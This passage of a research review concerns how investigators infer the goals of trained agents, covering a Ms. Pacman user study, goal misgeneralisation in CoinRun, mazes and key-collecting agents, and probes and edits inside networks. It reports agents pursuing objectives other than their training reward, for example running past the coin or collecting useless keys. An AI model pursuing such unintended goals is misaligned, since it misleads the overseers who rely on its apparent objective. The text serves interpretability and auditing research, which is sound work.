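All these results assume that the investigator knows roughly how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward, and a *planner* that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. Any reward at all is then compatible with any policy, because some planner leads from one to the other. For the parcel robot, the possible pairs include:

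- It wants to deliver parcels and plans well.
- It wants to avoid delivering parcels and always picks the worst action for that purpose.
- It wants nothing and simply follows fixed habits.
- It gets a reward for each action it happens to take, and looks no further ahead.

A preference for simplicity does not rule out the second robot, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so the first two pairs are about equally simple. The last two are among the simplest pairs that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than these.

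More varied observations, such as from days when the muddy corridor is dry, can help an investigator distinguish between some goals, but not between a competent robot that wants to deliver and a perverse one that does not, because the two make the same choice in every environment. To tell them apart, the investigator has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a judgement about which goals are plausible or what counts as acting sensibly.

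Even in ordinary cases, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is making a mistake or pursuing another goal. The parcel robot sometimes leaves B to charge, which could be a lapse or a second goal. The *Overcooked* cook that kept fumbling with an onion while holding soup may have been clearing the counter, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggested, or may have learned a useless habit. Training gives some reason to expect competence, since it favours behaviour that earns reward. But these cooks' training stopped early, so some of what they do is probably error.

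### How far a list of desires helps

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. In intention-aware policy graphs, these assumptions come from the explainee, who proposes the desires. Someone who proposes starting to cook, cooking and serving has already excluded the possibility that the agent wants to avoid making soup, along with countless stranger ones. Three desires leave only eight possible combinations of goals to consider, including none.

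The calculation requires no assumption about rationality. The robot at B delivers its parcel 80% of the time, whether or not delivery is its goal. The explainee assumes rationality when treating a value above the commitment threshold as an intention, because this supposes that the agent is competent enough for its usual results to reflect its goals. A low value does not establish that the agent lacks the goal. The idle cook in Unident_s, for example, may not have wanted to make soup or may never have learned how.

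A list of desires can also hide an ambiguity. If the list includes delivery but not mud, the high value for delivery looks like confirmation that delivery is the agent's goal, whereas an explainee who saw high values for both would know there was a choice to make between them. Inverse reinforcement learning at least makes the range of rival rewards explicit.

Explainees could reduce this risk by proposing rival goals that would have produced the same recordings. For the vacuum cleaner trained in flats with the charger under a window, they would propose "reach a window" as well as "reach the charger". They could then watch the robot in a flat where the charger is not under a window.

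## Tests against objectives that are known

An observer in a flat where the charger is not under a window can see whether the vacuum cleaner heads for the charger or the window. The people who trained the robot can check more than this, because they know the reward they used and can look inside the network. Researchers have made such checks on agents in games, and what they found depends on what "actual objective" means. It has at least three senses:

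- The *training reward* is the signal that training maximised, such as a point for each docking. The designers can simply look it up.
- The *behavioural objective* is what the robot competently pursues in new situations, such as getting to a window. Finding it requires new situations.
- A *represented goal* is a pattern inside the network that stands for a target, such as numbers that track the window's position, and that steers the robot. Finding it requires access to the network, and showing that it steers anything requires changing it.

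An explanation can describe an agent's reward correctly but its behaviour incorrectly, as "It wants to dock" would for the window-seeking robot.

### Naming the reward of a Ms. Pacman agent

Researchers seldom test explanations of trained agents on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that, of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in one survey, only 16 included a user study. Their own study tested whether people could name an agent's training reward from an explanation. It applies a proposal by Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, to measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

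Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Energy pills briefly turn the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them too. The agents used the same algorithm but had different rewards:

- *Eat Dots*: 1 for each dot.
- *Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts*: 1 for each pill and each ghost.
- *Survive*: 0.5 for each time step without losing a life.
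- *Lose a Life*: −0.5 for each time step alive, so that a quick death is best.

Each of the 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each explanation method. Every question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose one of the four goals.

| Method | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
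| Reward summary | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | A picture highlighting what most influences the next action | 22.5% |

Guessing gives 25% on average. With 400 answers per method, it would usually give between 21% and 29%, so the last two methods did no better than chance.

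The reward summary did better than chance mainly because of one agent. Participants identified Lose a Life 50.5% of the time and the other three goals about 30% of the time on average. Only the Lose a Life agent expects negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign. With next-action descriptions, participants identified Survive 46.5% of the time and the other goals about 23%. But they chose Survive in 144 of their 400 answers and the pills and ghosts goal in only 59, so part of their success came from guessing Survive more often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than to die.

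This preference would matter for a policy graph because the explainee has to propose the desires. Someone who watches an agent run into ghosts may conclude that it plays badly and never think to propose that it wants to lose.

People who watched videos did better than guessing for every goal, but their accuracy ranged from 69.3% for pills and ghosts to 40.5% for dots. For the dot-eating agent, more people chose pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41). For the Lose a Life agent, 45 people answered correctly, 28 chose pills and ghosts, and 21 chose Survive. In a short clip, an agent running towards a ghost to be caught may look much like one running to eat it. Saliency maps misled people, and the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

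Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With videos, 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" answers were right. With next-action descriptions, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but about 28% of those were right. They rated these descriptions almost as easy to understand as the videos (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), while the reward summary got the lowest ratings and the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, also of agents with different rewards, in which people performed poorly but felt confident. The finding that people like explanations by purpose is therefore weak evidence that such explanations inform them.

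Each person in the study answered only four questions per method, several found the task confusing, and there were no attention checks to catch those who clicked through. The only baseline was guessing. A group given no explanation would have been useful, because Winikoff found that a full explanation can be worse than none.

The most successful method that Towers and colleagues tested simply showed the agent's behaviour. They did not test a policy graph, but the result is encouraging for policy graphs, which are built from recordings. Because a graph takes effort to build, it ought to tell people more than a short video does.

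In this study, an answer was correct if it named the agent's training reward, but the agents sometimes acted in ways that did not suit their rewards. If the dot-eating agent had learned to chase pills instead, a participant who described its behaviour accurately would have lost a mark.

### A coin that is always at the end

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes such a mismatch in CoinRun, where an agent ran past a coin. Ward and colleagues later used that coin to test for intention. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than its training reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

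In the training levels, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, and touching it ended the level. When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles on its way to the end, so it had not lost its skills.

Suppose an auditor builds a policy graph from training levels alone and proposes two desires, to get the coin and to reach the right-hand end. The coin is always at the end, so the nodes one step from the coin are also the nodes one step from the end, and the two desires have the same S_d and a_d. If the agent survives 90% of levels, both have an intention value of 0.9 at the start. Every other number is also the same, including the gain of each action, the attributed intention probability and the expected intention.

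To tell the desires apart, the auditor needs levels where the coin is away from the end, and predicates that record the coin and the end separately. Suppose the agent dies in 10 of 100 such levels, touches the coin in 20 and reaches the end in 70. In a graph of these runs, the values at the start would be about 0.2 for the coin and 0.7 for the end.

The 0.2 need not reflect even a weak interest in the coin, because an agent that could not see coins would still bump into some of them. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen by treating the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, even when every training coin had been at the end. This may mean that it took some notice of coins, but *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, suggests that a similar small advantage in its own standard agent came from skill at avoiding monsters,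 lava and getting stuck.

The goal "reach the right-hand end" is ambiguous, since the agent might be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. They ran similar tests in two other games.

| New situation | Goals it separates | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Coin in a random place | The coin, or the end of the level | Usually ran past the coin |
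| Wall the agent can pass through | The wall, or moving right | Always went through |
| A yellow gem and a red line, after training on yellow lines | Lines, or yellow things | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Twice as many keys as chests, after training with twice as many chests | Opening chests, or collecting keys | Usually collected every key before opening the last chests |

The agent in the last row earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. An explainee who saw it only in the training levels would reasonably have concluded that it collected keys in order to open chests. In the new levels half the keys were useless, and the agent went out of its way to collect them anyway. An observer can tell that the agent pursued keys as a goal, and not just as a step towards opening chests, only because the extra keys were no longer useful.

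The permeable wall also revealed a mismatch between two parts of the CoinRun agent. Its training algorithm, PPO, trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's learning. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not detectably change when a coin was visible. The actor moved right, although the reward was for the coin. Anyone who used the critic's estimates to explain the agent's behaviour would therefore have misidentified its purpose.

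### A goal or just a habit?

An agent that always moves right might have no goal at all. To tell goals from habits, Langosco and colleagues compare two accounts of the path τ that an agent takes:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R) is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R.
- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d) is its probability if the agent is a "device" that follows some fixed rule d.

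The weights η express how plausible each reward or rule is before anyone sees the path. If the first probability is higher and the agent earns little of its training reward, it has misgeneralised its goal.

Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent in a small grid was pursuing a goal. It was 99.99% for an agent that kept going to where its target used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. They admit that the weights are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The calculation also assumes that a goal-seeking agent is fairly competent, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

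### Training that separates the goals

Later work showed that small changes in training can prevent the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues themselves found a great improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* kept the coins at the end but let a different kind of agent continue learning in the new levels without reward information, and it also learned to go for the coin. Mazes were harder, as an agent looking for cheese kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area in training.

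The variation that teaches an agent the difference also lets an auditor see it. If 2% of levels have a displaced coin, 1,500 recorded runs, the number used for each *Overcooked* graph, would include about 30 informative ones. The auditor would have to know to examine those runs separately, because the other 1,470 would dominate any overall average.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that separating goals this way ever ends. If a mouse runs towards cheese, it may want that piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later, or just to stop being hungry. Every experiment that rules out one description leaves finer ones. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that measures of it show only how well a formal model fits the system. They add that in a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese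 may be indistinguishable from one wandering at random. The *Overcooked* cook that spent 80% of its time waiting for onions posed the same difficulty.

Their argument counts against any claim to have found *the* goal of an agent. It is weaker against a comparison between two named goals, because we can observe whether a CoinRun agent turns aside for the coin. A behavioural objective is therefore always relative to the alternatives considered and the situations in which they were tested.

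### Targets inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right-hand corner region. They collected about 5,000 new mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three measures of distance, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

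Mini and colleagues infer that the agent has two goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. If a policy graph's predicates left out the distance to the cheese, the graph would merge situations in which the agent tends to pursue different goals. Its intention values would then show the agent pursuing the cheese about 70% of the time, without showing why.

About halfway through the network, its state consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, Mini and colleagues saw that the high values marked the position of the cheese. They then ran two kinds of experiment.

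In one test, the researchers replaced the 11 grids with the corresponding grids from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

In the other, they chose a position and set one of 32,768 numbers to a high value there. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

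These experiments show that the network contains a signal for the cheese's position and uses it to choose a route. They do not quite show that the signal is a goal, because an edit that puts a high value in an empty square may give the agent a false belief about where the cheese is and leave its goal unchanged.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

There is stronger evidence that an agent plans ahead in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a *model-free* agent, which has no built-in component for predicting the consequences of its actions. For each square of the board, they tested whether the network's internal state revealed the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also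 be "never".

To find out, Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict each answer from a weighted sum of the network's numbers. A probe for one square had only 160 adjustable weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their combined answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, as expected if it were still working them out.

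Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plan. Each probe supplies a direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to an answer, such as "never step here". Adding that direction at a square makes the network represent that answer more strongly. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

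| Edited plan | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's route | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers. Random directions of similar size worked surprisingly often, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network near the short route. Still, the probes' directions did much better in every layer.

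In every successful case, the agent still pushed the boxes onto the targets. The edits changed only how it did this, which is evidence that it represents a plan rather than a goal. They are therefore most relevant to the policy graph's answer to "How will you do it?" That answer is a route pieced together from earlier runs, and with a network like this one, an investigator could check it against the planned route the network represents.

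### A language model with an unnecessary key

More recent work combines behavioural tests with probes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grids described in text. The known objective was an instruction in the prompt.

The model succeeded in every run in which it needed a key to open a door on the way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When there were two equally short paths and a key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. They conjecture that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A policy graph built only from grids with a locked door would not have shown that the model picks up keys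 it doesn't need.

They also trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid, which turned out to be imprecise. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the model and its target within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the target. The 58% figure would be more informative with a baseline, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some wrong moves would look right on an inaccurate map by chance. A policy graph cannot distinguish between these two causes of mistakes, because it does not represent the agent's beliefs.

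Editing the network worked much less well than it did in Sokoban. The model's choices changed only when Arghal and colleagues altered all its layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. A probe can therefore find information that researchers do not yet know how to use to steer the model, and finding it does not prove the model relies on it in that form.

### Checks that policy graphs have not had

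Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues left human studies out of scope. Montese and colleagues plan to study how explanations affect non-experts' trust. Trust is worth measuring, but the Ms. Pacman results suggest it could rise without people understanding the agent any better.

A user study has tested a related kind of graph, but only as a baseline. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gave 20 people two trials each, one with a new kind of summary and one with the agents' policy graphs side by side. Participants were more accurate with the new summary when answering questions about how the agents coordinated their tasks. The graphs had no intention values, and the questions were not about goals.

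The *Overcooked* experiments come closest to recovering a known reward. The cooks earned points only for deliveries, and one of the proposed desires was to serve soup. But the researchers knew the rules when they wrote the desires, so the result could not show whether someone without that knowledge would find the reward using the method. The driving study had no reward to recover because people were driving.

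Neither group compared its attributions with evidence from inside a network. This was impossible for the cars, but the cooks were trained networks. Probes might have helped explain why one cook kept fumbling with an onion while holding soup. If its network tracked free counter space, and editing that signal stopped the fumbling, there would be some support for the suggestion that the cook was clearing the counter.

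### A test that would do all three

One experiment, with three teams working separately, could supply all the missing evidence. The mazes are a good setting because researchers have already found both misgeneralisation and internal signals there.

1. *Training.* One team trains 24 agents, six for each of four rewards: reaching the cheese, reaching a gem, reaching the top right-hand corner, and staying away from the cheese. For half of the agents, the cheese and the gem are always in that corner during training. For the others, they are in random places. The team keeps the rewards secret.
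2. *Attribution.* A second team receives 1,500 training runs per agent. Before seeing them, it fixes its predicates, its list of desires, its commitment threshold and a deadline for fulfilment. It then states how probable each reward is for each agent, and how often the agent will reach each target in new mazes.
3. *New mazes.* The training team runs the agents in mazes where the cheese, the gem and the corner are far apart, and counts what they reach. The attribution team then receives 100 of these runs and may revise its answers.
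4. *Internal evidence.* A third team, which has the networks but not the graphs, looks for signals that track each target and edits them to see whether the agent changes course.
5. *People.* Participants see no explanation, a short video, the graph's answers, or the video and the answers together. They name the reward, predict where the agent will go in a new maze, and rate their confidence.

The forecasts in the second step would test the intention values directly by comparing them with what the agents do next. The prediction in the last step guards against the difficulty in the Ms. Pacman study, because a participant can correctly predict where an agent will go even if the agent has learned something other than its reward.

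The scoring should reward teams for reporting uncertainty when the evidence fits several goals equally well. If an agent heads for the corner and the cheese and gem are always there, nobody can tell from its training runs which of the three it wants. The *Brier score* adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities, so lower is better. If the three goals are equally likely, a team that gives each a probability of one-third scores 0.67, while a team that picks one with certainty averages 1.33. The attribution team would also have to say in advance how it converts intention values into probabilities, because an intention value is not the probability that the agent has a goal.

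The internal evidence is ambiguous for the same reason. An agent could use a signal that tracks the cheese either to seek the cheese or to avoid it. To find out which, the third team would have to move the signal and see whether the agent heads toward the new location or away from it.

Gyevnar and Towers pointed out that asking people to identify an agent's goal is pointless if the explanation names it. A list of intention values comes close to naming it, because participants could just pick the goal with the largest value. A test of the graph with people should therefore include agents for which the largest values are tied or point to the wrong goal, to see whether participants notice and become less confident.

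The test would need only a modest number of participants. If people who saw only the video were right 53% of the time, as in Ms. Pacman, and the graph's answers raised this to 65%, about 260 independent answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Several answers from the same person provide less information than independent ones, so the number of answers needed would be higher.

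Much of the material for these tests already exists. Langosco et al. and Mini et al. have published the code for their mazes, Towers et al. have published their survey results and explanation methods, and the Barcelona researchers have released pgeon, their library for building policy graphs.
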